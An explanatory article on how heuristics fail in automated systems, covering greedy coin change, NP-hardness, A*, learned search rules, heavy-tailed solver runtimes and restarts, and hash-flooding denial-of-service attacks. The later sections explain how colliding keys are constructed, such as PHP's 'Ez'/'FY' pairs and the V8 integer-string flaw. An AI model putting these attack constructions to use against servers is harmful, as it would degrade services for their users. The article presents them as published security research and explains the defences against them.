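# How heuristics fail in automated decision systems: slow processing, wrong outputs and deliberately induced failure

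## What a heuristic is and how it can fail

A heuristic is a procedure that usually gives a good enough result quickly but does not guarantee the best or correct one on every input. An email filter uses a heuristic when it marks a message as junk because it contains certain phrases, and so does a driver who always takes the road that points most directly towards the destination. The alternative is an exact algorithm, which always returns a correct or optimal answer, however long that takes.

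Many heuristics run inside automated decision systems, whose output takes effect with little or no human judgement in each case. Such systems approve card payments, plan delivery rounds, stop benefit payments and place orders on stock exchanges. A person who follows a rule of thumb can often see that a case is unusual and set the rule aside. In an automated decision system, usually nobody looks at the individual case, so a bad result from a heuristic leads to a refused payment or a late delivery unless another part of the software catches it.

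Engineers judge a heuristic by its worst case, which is its running time or error on the least favourable input, and its average case, which is the mean over the inputs expected in use. The two can differ greatly. For example, a route planner that normally answers in a fifth of a second might need an hour on one awkward map.

### From input to action

A delivery company's route planner shows where a heuristic fits into a decision. The planner takes a list of forty addresses and a table of driving times between them. A rule scores each possible next stop by its driving time from the van's current position. A search then uses these scores to build a route, repeatedly adding the nearest remaining address until none are left. Other systems use a threshold instead of a search. For instance, a bank's fraud model scores each payment, and the bank's software blocks every payment that scores above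 a set number.

An acceptance test then checks whether the output is good enough to act on. The planner's test might check that the route visits every address and fits into an eight-hour shift. If the route passes, the software sends it to the driver's phone. If it fails, the software needs a fallback, a simpler or safer action such as reusing yesterday's route or passing the job to a dispatcher.

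This acceptance test checks that the route is workable, which is much easier than checking that it is the shortest. A route that wastes an hour of driving passes as long as it ends within the shift. The test also uses the same table of driving times as the search, so if a bridge closed that morning, both will be wrong.

### A worked example with coins

A machine that gives change in coins of 1, 3 and 4, and should use as few coins as possible, might use the heuristic of repeatedly paying out the largest coin that fits the remaining amount. Programmers call this kind of rule greedy because it takes the step that looks best now without regard to later ones. To make 6, the machine pays three coins (4+1+1), when two would have been enough (3+3).

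An exact algorithm for the same task builds a table of the fewest coins needed for each amount, starting with the smallest amount. The last coin paid must be a 1, a 3 or a 4, so each entry is one more than the smallest of the entries 1, 3 and 4 places before it. The entries for the amounts 1 to 5 are 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2. For 6, the algorithm compares the entries for 5, 3 and 2, which are 2, 1 and 2, adds one to the smallest, and returns two coins.

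The greedy rule uses one coin too many on 6, 10, 14 and every fourth amount after that, and is optimal on all the others. The optimality gap is the difference in quality between a heuristic's answer and the best possible one, and here it is at most one coin. Between 1 and 100 the rule falls short on 24 amounts, so if every amount is equally likely, the average gap is 0.24 coins. But if most customers need 6 in change, the average rises close to one coin, even though the software is the same. A heuristic's average performance therefore depends on the inputs it receives, and an average measured on one mix of inputs becomes unreliable when the mix changes.

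The example also shows how a heuristic failure differs from a programming bug. If the machine paid out 4+1 for 6, its code would be breaking its designers' rule, and a programmer could correct the code. When it pays 4+1+1, the code follows the rule exactly, but the rule wrongly assumes that taking the largest coin never prevents the best overall result. With American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, that assumption holds for every amount, so the same code is always optimal. Testing the code against its specification will never reveal the problem, because the code meets the specification. Someone has to compare the output with the best answer or work out which inputs break the assumption.

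### Three failures

The first way a heuristic can fail is by using more resources than it saves. Every heuristic has some overhead, which is the time or other resources spent running it. Suppose a shortcut takes time $h$ on each request and spares the system an exact computation that takes time $e$ on a fraction $p$ of requests. The average time per request is then $h + (1-p)e$, which is less than $e$ only if $h < pe$. If the exact computation takes 100 milliseconds, and a 20-millisecond shortcut makes it unnecessary one time in ten, the average rises to 110 milliseconds. Every answer is still correct, so a test that checks only answers will not detect the slowdown. This trade-off arises in A* search, a standard method for finding routes, whenever it estimates the distance still to go.

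Another kind of failure is an accepted wrong output, in which the heuristic returns an answer that is incorrect, or much worse than the best one, and the acceptance test passes it. If the test catches the bad answer, the system spends extra time on a fallback, so the result is a delay instead of an error. How bad an answer must be to count as wrong depends on the purpose. The customer who receives 4+1+1 has the right money, and the one extra coin may not matter, but it matters more if the machine is running short of 1s.

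An induced failure is one that someone causes deliberately through their choice of input. A prankster who knows the greedy rule can keep asking the coin machine for 6 in change, and each request uses up two 1s. Once the 1s are gone, the machine pays a 4 on the next request and cannot pay the remaining 2, even though it has plenty of 3s and could have paid 3+3.

Induced failures are defined by their cause, and their effect is always overhead, an accepted wrong output, or both. Both can occur when an attacker's input uses up the time allowed for a careful method and the system falls back on a cruder one, which gives a wrong answer that passes the test.

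| Effect | The input arises in ordinary use | Someone chose the input to cause the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The heuristic costs more time than it saves | A shortcut rarely applies to the requests that arrive | An attacker sends requests on which the shortcut never helps |
| The system accepts a wrong output | A customer happens to need 6 in change | A prankster asks for 6 until the 1s run out |

Which measure is useful depends on whether a failure is accidental or deliberate. In ordinary use, a very bad input may turn up once in a million requests, and the average case gives a fair forecast of the resources the system will need. An attacker who finds that input can send it every time. The average over past traffic then no longer predicts much, and the worst case is the figure to plan for.

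### Why systems use heuristics

A system may use a heuristic because the fact it needs is missing. A welfare agency seldom has direct proof that a family has moved abroad, so it uses a proxy, a quantity that is easy to obtain and stands in for the fact. The UK tax authority did this when it used travel records to decide who could still receive child benefit. A system may also need an answer within milliseconds, when a better answer that comes later is useless. And when there are few past records, a simple rule that ignores most of the available information can predict better than a complex model, which fits chance patterns in those records that will not recur.

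The remaining reason is that many planning and allocation problems are too hard for any method to solve exactly and quickly on every input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since 300 people form only 44,850 pairs. But Fortnow writes that nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every possible group.

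Computer scientists treat an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest delivery round is NP-hard, and so are many problems of scheduling staff and packing loads. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

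NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no method can solve an NP-hard problem both exactly and quickly on every input. There may still be an exact method that is usually fast, or a fast one that usually finds a good answer. People often read too much into NP-hardness, and for decades students learned that proving it was a respectable reason to give up. Fortnow rejects that lesson in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), pointing out that good tools now solve many practical instances of such problems, or come close to the best answer.

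### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many researchers relied on a stronger assumption about how slow exact methods must be. It concerned 3-SAT, a standard test problem in the theory of computation. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables. Each condition gives values for three variables and is met if at least one of them takes its given value. Solving the instance means deciding whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps.

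The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant $c$ greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$. Clever methods might make $c$ small, but doubling the number of variables would still square the running time. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis was about worst-case time.

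It is false. On 26 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a refutation in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and its rival Anthropic released its own the next day. Fortnow sets out the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). With $m$ standing for the number of conditions, the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is at most a fixed power of $n+m$ multiplied by $2^{C n f(n)}$, where $C$ is a constant and

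$$f(n)=\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

The exponent still grows with $n$, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, which contradicts the hypothesis. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with an algorithm that also counts the solutions. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. Both refutations have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

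Many results that certain problems have no fast exact method assumed the hypothesis or its stronger variant, and the refutation disproves both. The results may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they now need other proofs. The new algorithm also does not extend to every hard problem. For the travelling salesman problem, the textbook form of the delivery round, the best exact algorithms still take roughly $2^n$ steps for $n$ stops in the worst case. That is about a trillion steps for 40 stops, and each additional stop doubles the number.

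Even for 3-SAT the gain is out of practical reach, because the factor $f(n)$, which multiplies $n$ in the exponent, shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant $C$, the factor equals 1 at 65,536 variables, which means no saving over exhaustive search. It falls to one half only when $n$ reaches $2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits. Szeider calculated from the algorithm's actual settings, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the version that attains the bound above is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, so it saves nothing on any input that a computer could store.

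The programs that engineers use for such problems rely on a different method, conflict-driven clause learning. The program guesses a value for one variable and works out everything that the guess forces, continuing until it finishes or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it records a new condition that rules out the combination responsible, then backs up and tries again. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method in practice. A proof that P equals NP would not necessarily change this, since Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity that it might come with an algorithm too slow to use. He adds that even if P and NP were proved different, programs could still work well on the problems people care about.

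Conflict-driven clause learning is an exact algorithm that uses a heuristic to choose which variable to guess next. A poor choice can make the program slow but cannot make its final answer wrong, because the program stops only when it has found a solution or ruled out every possibility. Solvers that use this algorithm still take exponential time on some formulas from practical work.

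## Search guidance that costs more time than it saves

A conflict-driven solver needs a heuristic to choose its next variable, and running that heuristic takes time, as it does in most search programs. These programs move through states, each a possible situation or partial solution, such as a van's position on a map or a half-filled timetable. To expand a state, the program generates every state it can reach from there in one step. Guidance is a heuristic that ranks the states, so that the program expands the promising ones first and may never need the rest.

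If the program examines $N$ states, and each one takes time $c$ to expand and time $h$ for the heuristic, the total time is

$$T = N(c+h).$$

Guidance lowers $N$, the number of states expanded, but adds $h$, the time to compute the heuristic, to each one. Suppose an unguided search expands 1,000,000 states at 1 microsecond each, which takes 1 second. A heuristic cuts the number to 100,000 but adds 20 microseconds per state, so the search takes 100,000 × 21 microseconds, or 2.1 seconds. To break even, the heuristic would have to cut the number of states by a factor of 21, to about 47,600, or run in 9 microseconds per state.

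The same heuristic can save a lot of time in another program. If expanding a state means running a simulation that takes a millisecond, the unguided search takes 1,000 seconds and the guided one takes 102. Engineers often compare search methods by the number of states expanded, because that number does not depend on the computer. But it leaves out the time spent computing $h$, so in the first program the count improves tenfold even though the search takes longer.

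### A* search

A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, looks for the cheapest path from a start to a goal. It gives each state $n$ a score,

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the remaining cost from $n$ to the goal. By convention the letter is the same, but $h(n)$ is an estimated distance, while $h$ in the formula for $T$ is the time spent computing it. The method works as follows:

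1. Put the start in a queue, with $g = 0$.
2. Take out the state with the lowest $f$.
3. If that state is the goal, stop and return the path to it.
4. Otherwise, expand the state. For each neighbour, work out the cost of reaching it by this path. If the neighbour is new, or this path is cheaper than the best one on record, store the path and put the neighbour in the queue.
5. Go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, there is no path.

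Suppose a van can reach a customer by the ring road, which takes 20 minutes to a junction and 20 more from there, or by a bridge, which takes 10 minutes to reach and 40 more from there. The estimated remaining time is 15 minutes from the junction and 35 from the bridge. A* adds each estimate to the time already driven, which gives scores of 35 for the junction and 45 for the bridge. It expands the junction first and adds the customer's location to the queue with a score of 40. Because 40 is lower than 45, A* selects that location next and returns the 40-minute route without expanding the bridge.

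Both estimates in this example are admissible, meaning they never exceed the true remaining cost. For driving times, the straight-line distance divided by the highest legal speed is always admissible. If the estimate is admissible and no step has negative cost, A* always returns a lowest-cost path. Suppose the customer is in the queue with a 50-minute route when a 40-minute route exists. Some state on the better route must still be in the queue with its correct $g$. Because its estimate is not too high, its score is at most 40, so A* will remove it from the queue before accepting the 50-minute route.

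An inadmissible estimate removes this guarantee. If the estimate from the ring-road junction rises to 35 minutes, the junction's score becomes 55. A* then expands the bridge, puts the customer in the queue with a score of 50, and returns the 50-minute route. But if no estimate is more than 15 minutes too high, and the estimate at the goal is zero, the route can be at most 15 minutes longer than the best one.

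On a finite graph, A* with an inadmissible estimate still finds a path to the goal if one exists, as long as the estimates are finite and no step has negative cost. The path may be poor and the search slow. Some introductions to the subject wrongly state that A* may never find the goal in this case, because it runs into a dead end or shuttles between two states. After a dead end, A* takes the next state from the queue. It cannot shuttle back and forth because it puts a state back in the queue only after finding a lower-cost path to it, and going round in a circle never lowers a path's cost. The warning does apply to methods that remember only their current state, and to A* on an infinite graph, where bad estimates can keep the search on one branch forever.

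Weighted A* is designed to overestimate the remaining distance. It scores each state as $g(n) + w\,h(n)$, with a weight $w$ greater than 1. This favours states that look close to the goal, so the search usually reaches it after fewer expansions. If $h(n)$ is admissible, the path found is at most $w$ times as long as the shortest one. With a weight of 1.5, if the fastest route to a customer takes 40 minutes, the search returns a route of at most 60 minutes. The speed-up is not guaranteed, and where the estimates are misleading, a higher weight can increase the number of states expanded.

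More accurate estimates reduce the number of states A* examines, but they usually take longer to compute. An estimate of zero takes no computation but gives no guidance. A perfect estimate would lead A* straight to the goal, but computing it can mean solving the whole problem again at every state.

### Learned rules that slow a planner down

In the 1980s, researchers tried to get planning programs to learn their own guidance. One such program was PRODIGY, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. After solving a problem, it analysed why a choice had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into a control rule, such as one to reject a certain step under certain conditions. At every later decision, it had to test which of its rules applied.

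Testing whether a learned rule applies can take longer than the search the rule avoids, which researchers call the utility problem. According to Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, a learned rule, like any other shortcut, must save more time in total than the system spends testing whether it applies.

PRODIGY therefore tracked how much time each rule took to use and how much it was estimated to save, and dropped the rules that took more than they saved. In *Book Review*, a review of Minton's book on PRODIGY, Zito-Wolf (1991) reports that the system typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times faster in three test domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop), which was close to the gain from rules written by hand. Zito-Wolf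 expected a larger gain, because rules that remove options at every choice should save exponentially more time as problems grow. The published results did not clearly show this.

PRODIGY's estimates of how much a rule saved could also be wrong. It estimated the savings from a single example and credited that amount each time the rule applied. It ignored interactions between rules, so two rules that cut off the same dead end could both get credit for it. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, tested the system on a domain called BIN-WORLD. Without learning, the planner took 346 seconds to solve 100 test problems. With the rules PRODIGY had learned and kept, it took about 6,000 seconds, and most of the slowdown came from one rule.

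Gratch and DeJong's own program, COMPOSER, measured candidate rules before using them. During training it recorded which parts of the search a rule would have avoided, without letting the rule change the search. From the time those parts took, it subtracted the time spent testing the rule's conditions. It adopted a rule only when these measurements showed a net saving with 90% confidence. In BIN-WORLD it adopted none, so planning still took 346 seconds. Measuring rules this way also adds time to training, because the program tests each candidate rule without benefiting from it. A rival method with stricter statistical guarantees adopted no rules within the 100 training problems.

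*The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) also found that one bad rule can be enough to cause a slowdown. Tambe and colleagues studied Soar, a program intended as a basis for general intelligence. When Soar solved a subproblem, it stored the result as a new rule, called a chunk, so that it could skip the work next time. They measured how many actions Soar needed, and the time per action, before and after learning. The table shows five of their eight tasks.

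| Task | Chunks learned | Actions before ÷ after | Time per action before ÷ after | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 6.59 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.54 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.53 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.13 | 0.57 | 5.22 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.59 | 0.89 | 10.27 |

Learning reduced the number of actions in every task. On the magic square, it cut the number of actions ($N$ in the formula for $T$) by a factor of 6.59, but each action ($c+h$) took about 25 times as long, so Soar ended up four times slower after learning just five chunks.

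The time went into matching, the process of checking whether a chunk's conditions fit the current situation. For example, a rule might apply when a chain of ten links connects two points. If every point has three outgoing links, the matcher may have to try $3^{10}$, or 59,049, chains from a single starting point. Search guidance may have led Soar along one path when it first solved such a problem, but that guidance did not affect matching, so using the chunk could mean trying all the paths that the original search had avoided.

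Tambe and colleagues found chunks that were slow to match in only four of the several dozen tasks that people had programmed in Soar. To solve the problem, they restricted the language of the rules so that the time to match a rule grows only in proportion to its length. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* points out that a task may then need many more rules. A large collection of rules can slow a program down even if each rule is quick to match.

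Today's conflict-driven solvers face the same trade-off, because every condition they record after a contradiction takes time to check. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) notes that too many recorded conditions slow the solver's reasoning and use too much memory. Solvers therefore regularly delete the conditions that seem least useful, according to *G-RRM* (2026).

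### Running times with heavy tails

The number of states a program searches can also vary enormously between runs of the same program on the same problem. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) demonstrated this for backtracking search, in which a program fills in a solution one value at a time and, when it gets stuck, undoes an earlier choice and tries another. The test problem was an 11-by-11 grid with about 30% of its cells already filled, to be completed so that each of 11 symbols appears once in every row and column.

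The researchers ran the program 10,000 times on the same grid. The runs differed only because the program chose at random among options that its heuristic rated about equally good. Half of the runs finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still going after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs found a solution within 1,000 backtracks, while 5% had found none after a million.

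Distributions like these have heavy tails. If $X$ is the number of backtracks in a run, the chance of a very long run follows

$$P(X > x) \approx Cx^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 2. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more common very long runs are. Gomes and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.466 for the grid, which means that doubling an already high limit on backtracks still leaves 72% of the unfinished runs unfinished. For the timetable, the estimate was 0.219, and the same doubling leaves 86%.

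When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean. A real search has a finite number of possibilities to try, so its mean is finite, but it can be too large to measure in practice. In the grid experiment, the average number of backtracks kept jumping as the researchers added runs, while the median stayed at 1.

Ordinary testing can easily miss rare, very long runs. If one run in 200 gets stuck, a test of 100 runs has a 61% chance of containing no stuck runs. An automated scheduler could therefore pass its tests but occasionally fail to produce a timetable by the deadline once in service.

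Gomes and colleagues attribute the long runs to a few critical variables whose values largely determine all the others. In a schedule, for example, once a handful of difficult tasks have a slot, the rest are often easy to schedule. If the heuristic picks the critical variables first, the run is short. If it makes a bad choice early on, the program may try an exponential number of settings for unimportant variables, none of which can fix the mistake. The researchers offered this as an intuitive explanation and had not yet proved it.

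The same study found heavy tails on most of the solvable problems that needed substantial search, but not on some easy problems or on any unsolvable one. Learning from contradictions made the tails lighter. On a logistics problem, $\alpha$ was 0.360 for a solver without such learning and 0.670 for a solver with it.

Current solvers are still sensitive to the details of a problem. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) reports that scrambling certain formulas slowed a conflict-driven solver and increased the size of the formulas' "proofdoors", a structural property that the paper links to the solver's performance. This is weaker evidence of heavy tails than the experiments from 2000, because it compares altered formulas instead of repeated runs on a single formula.

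### Why restarts help

A simple remedy for very long runs is to stop early and restart with new random choices. Suppose a run takes 1 second with probability one half and 1,000 seconds otherwise, for a mean of 500.5 seconds. If the program restarts after each second without a solution, every attempt has an even chance of success, so it needs two attempts, or 2 seconds, on average. The chance that it needs more than 10 seconds is less than one in a thousand.

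More generally, if $X$ is the length of a run and the program restarts after time $t$, the expected total time is

$$\frac{E[\min(X,t)]}{P(X \le t)}.$$

With restarts, the expected total search time is the average time spent on one attempt divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the timetabling experiment, a limit of 1,000 backtracks gives each attempt an 80% chance of succeeding, so the expected total is at most 1,250 backtracks. Without restarts, the 5% of runs that exceed a million backtracks raise the mean above 50,000.

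Restarts can help even when most runs are long. On a scheduling problem for a league of 16 sports teams, Gomes and colleagues measured a median of over 2,000,000 backtracks, but about 1% of the runs needed fewer than 10,000. With restarts every 10,000 backtracks, the expected total is at most about a million. On hard problems in planning, scheduling and circuit design, the researchers used restarts to make the search up to a hundred times faster. Running several differently randomised copies in parallel also takes advantage of the short runs.

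Restarts are useful when a run that has already lasted a long time is likely to last much longer. Wörz and Lorenz prove this for long-tailed running times, where the probability that a run will last another minute approaches 1 the longer it has lasted. If every run took exactly 10 seconds, a program that restarted after each second would never finish. Restarts also don't help if the program makes the same choices every time. And if a problem has no solution, a program with a fixed limit on each run may never prove it, unless it keeps what it learned in earlier runs or gradually raises the limit.

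The best limit depends on the distribution of running times, which is usually unknown. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published a schedule that works without this information. The lengths of the runs, in some fixed unit of time, are

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$$

Each time the program finishes a run longer than any before it, it has spent the same total time on every run length used so far. The first 15 runs contain eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. The program therefore tries many short runs without ruling out long ones. In the example with 1-second and 1,000-second runs, the schedule takes about 2.2 seconds on average with a unit of 1 second, compared with 2 seconds for the best fixed limit. In general, its expected time exceeds that of the best limit by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm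 of the best expected time. No other schedule that doesn't use the distribution of run times can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

Restarts are a standard part of conflict-driven solvers, and *G-RRM* gives heavy-tailed running times as one of the reasons. When a solver restarts, it drops all its current guesses but keeps many of the conditions it has recorded. Luby's fixed schedule is still in heavy use, but most solvers are switching to a method from the solver Glucose, according to *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*. Glucose scores each new condition by how many separate guesses contributed to it, with fewer being better, and restarts when recent scores are clearly worse than the average for the whole run.

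## Inputs that force hash tables and text matching into their slowest case

Almost every program that handles data from the internet uses hash tables and text matching. Both return correct results on every input, so a heuristic failure affects only their speed. Programmers expect them to be fast because they assume the data will not contain a pattern that forces the program to repeat the same work many times. Someone who knows how a component works can choose data that contains such a pattern.

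An algorithmic complexity attack induces failure by sending small inputs that force a disproportionate amount of computation. It therefore needs much less bandwidth than an attack that floods a server with traffic.

### How a hash table works

A hash table stores items under keys, such as customer records under email addresses, and can find any item without searching through the rest. A hash function turns the key into a number, called its hash. The program divides the hash by the number of slots in the table and uses the remainder as the slot number. In a table with 8 slots, a key with the hash 29 goes into slot 5.

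Two keys collide if they belong in the same slot. One common design keeps a list in each slot, and before adding a key, the program compares it with every key already in that list to avoid storing it twice. If $n$ keys spread evenly over about $n$ slots, the lists stay short, and inserting all the keys takes a number of steps proportional to $n$. But if all the keys go into one slot, the second key needs one comparison, the third needs two, and so on. The total is

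$$0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1) = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

If every key lands in the same slot, inserting 1,000 keys takes 499,500 comparisons, and inserting 100,000 takes about 5 billion. This almost never happens by accident. The chance that even ten random keys all land in the same one of 1,000 slots is 1 in $10^{27}$.

### The first attacks

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that an attacker could easily force a hash table into its slowest case. The attacker has to know the hash function, control the keys, and get enough of them into the table. If the software's source code is public, the attacker can read the hash function there.

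One of Crosby and Wallach's targets was the programming language Perl. Its hash function starts with an internal value of zero and updates it with each character. In 30 minutes of computing time, they found 46 eight-letter strings that bring the value back to zero. Because zero is also the starting value, three of these strings in a row give zero too, which produced $46^3$, or 97,336, colliding strings of 24 letters without further search.

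Inserting about 90,000 such strings took Perl 6,506 seconds, or nearly two hours. The same version took less than 2 seconds to insert a similar set of strings built to collide in another version of Perl, which uses a different hash function.

The researchers also attacked Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for signs of intrusion. Bro computed a hash for each packet by combining the sender's address and the destination port with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and returns a 1 wherever they differ. Flipping a bit in the address and the matching bit in the port leaves the hash unchanged, so the researchers could construct 65,536 packets with the same hash. Bro normally processed about 1,200 packets per second, but only 24 per second during the attack. As it fell behind, the operating system discarded packets that Bro had not yet read. Attack traffic of 16 kilobits per second,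 less than a dial-up modem can carry, caused the server to lose 71% of its incoming packets. Bro cannot raise an alarm about packets it never reads, so an intruder could use the slowdown to avoid detection.

The effect was much smaller on Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages. It took 14.57 minutes to load about 143,000 colliding web addresses, compared with 10.55 minutes for random ones.

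Another program, dnscache, already had a defence, which was to stop after checking 100 entries in a list and treat the item as missing. Aumasson and Bernstein (2012), in *SipHash*, trace the name "hash flooding" to a comment in dnscache's 1999 source code. They point out that this defence works for a cache, which can discard data, but most applications need to keep everything they receive.

### Secret seeds

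The standard remedy is to mix a random secret, called a seed or key, into the hash function each time the program starts. An attacker who knows the function still cannot work out which inputs will collide. Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, which guarantees that any two different inputs have only a small chance of colliding if the secret is chosen at random. Their version multiplies each part of the input by a secret number and adds the results. In a test with data from main memory, it processed 33 megabytes per second, compared with 50 for a simple XOR function.

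Perl and one version of Ruby adopted random seeds after this work, but many other languages did not. In an advisory on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Klink and Wälde (2011) reported that PHP, Java, ASP.NET, Python, V8 and older versions of Ruby were still fully or partly vulnerable. Web servers made the attack easy because they automatically put the fields of a submitted form into a hash table.

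PHP's hash function multiplies the running value by 33 and adds the code of the next character. The codes for E and z are 69 and 122, and those for F and Y are 70 and 89. The pairs "Ez" and "FY" collide because 69 × 33 + 122 and 70 × 33 + 89 both equal 2,399. The strings "EzEz", "EzFY", "FYEz" and "FYFY" also collide with one another, and each additional pair of letters doubles the number of colliding strings.

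Klink and Wälde found that a 2-megabyte form with colliding field names took the Java server Tomcat about 44 minutes to process. They put the figure for typical Ruby frameworks at about six hours. Tomcat's developers responded by limiting the number of fields, to 10,000 by default. Oracle decided that Java itself did not need a fix.

A secret seed may not be enough. Aumasson and Bernstein argue that attackers can learn about collisions by timing a server's responses, because looking up a key takes longer when another key is already in its slot. Functions that only multiply and add are then easy to break. Suppose each key is a pair of numbers $(m_0, m_1)$ with the hash $k_0m_0 + k_1m_1$, where $k_0$ and $k_1$ are secret. If the attacker discovers that (3, 5) and (4, 9) collide, then $k_0 + 4k_1$ must be a multiple of the number of slots. Adding (1, 4) to a key therefore never changes its slot,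 so (5, 13), (6, 17) and all later keys in this series collide too.

Their alternative, SipHash, is a keyed function whose output for a new input should be unpredictable even to someone who has seen many earlier outputs. It took 141 processor cycles to hash 16 bytes, compared with 82 and 126 for two fast functions without this protection. An attacker can still look for collisions by trial and error, but in a table with about $n$ slots, finding $n$ colliding strings requires sending about $n^2$ strings, so the attacker has to do as much work as the server.

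### The Node.js flaw of 2026

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, is built on V8, the JavaScript engine Google develops for Chrome. Engineers added a random seed to V8 soon after the 2011 disclosure, but Node.js later lost this protection by accident. V8's *About that hash flooding vulnerability in Node.js…* explains that the engine can load a saved snapshot of its initial memory, which reduces startup time from more than 200 milliseconds to less than 3. The snapshot contains hash tables built with one seed, so every copy of Node.js that loaded it used that seed.

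The developers knew this and had turned snapshots off. In 2015 they turned them back on after confusing the hash seed with a different random value, and nobody noticed the mistake until 2017. V8 now chooses a new seed after loading a snapshot and rebuilds the affected tables. In 2025 the developers repaired a similar fault, after a switch to a new hash function left fixed constants in place of random ones.

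The next flaw, CVE-2026-21717, involved strings that V8 had always hashed without a seed. Cheung describes the problem and her fix in *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8*. V8 used a secret seed to hash ordinary text, but the hash of a string of digits such as "1234" was the number itself, with the string's length stored in higher bits. This applied to whole numbers below $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million.

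In a table with 32,768 slots, the length bits do not affect the slot, which is the remainder after dividing the number by 32,768. The strings "1234", "34002" and "525522" all go in slot 1234, because 34,002 is 32,768 + 1,234 and 525,522 is 16 × 32,768 + 1,234.

Each slot in V8's string table holds at most one string. If a slot is occupied by a different string, V8 moves on by one slot, then by two, then by three, until it finds the string it is looking for or an empty slot. A search that starts at slot 1234 continues to 1235, 1237 and 1240. An attacker can choose numbers that fill the slots along this path and then repeat one string many times, so that V8 follows the whole path on each repetition. If the attacker doubles both the length of the path and the number of repetitions, the work quadruples.

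About 2 megabytes of such input stalled a powerful MacBook for around half a minute. The input was in JSON, a format that web servers routinely accept. Node.js normally handles many users' requests on a single thread, so one malicious request can make the other users wait.

Node.js' *March 2026 Security Releases* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity. Cheung points out that the attack would not work well against every server. For example, the popular framework Express accepts at most 100 kilobytes per request by default, a twentieth of the size used in the demonstration. If the work grows with the square of the input size, a 100-kilobyte request would cause a delay of less than a tenth of a second.

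### A secret hash that V8 can reverse

V8 could not simply use a seeded hash for these strings too, because it also relied on the hash to store the number. When a program converts "42" to a number or uses it as a position in a list, V8 reads 42 directly from the hash instead of going through the characters. With an irreversible function such as SipHash, V8 would have to read the string again, which is slow if the string is not in the processor's fast memory. The engineers therefore needed a permutation of the 24-bit numbers, a function that gives every input its own output and that anyone who knows the secret can reverse.

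Cheung first tried two simple methods, and neither prevented collisions. The first was to XOR each number with a secret. In binary, 1,234 and 34,002 have the same last 15 digits, which determine the slot in a table of 32,768 slots. XOR with any secret changes those digits in the same way for both numbers, so they still share a slot. The second was to multiply each number by a secret $a$ and add a secret $b$. The two results differ by $32{,}768a$, a multiple of the number of slots, so the numbers collide again. With either method, the attacker can be sure the numbers will share a slot without knowing which one.

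The final design repeats two operations three times, using a different secret odd number $m_i$ in each round:

$$x \leftarrow x \oplus \lfloor x / 2^{12} \rfloor, \qquad x \leftarrow m_i x \bmod 2^{24}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR. The first operation mixes the upper 12 bits of the number into the lower 12. The second multiplies by the secret and keeps the last 24 bits. After the third round, V8 performs the first operation once more.

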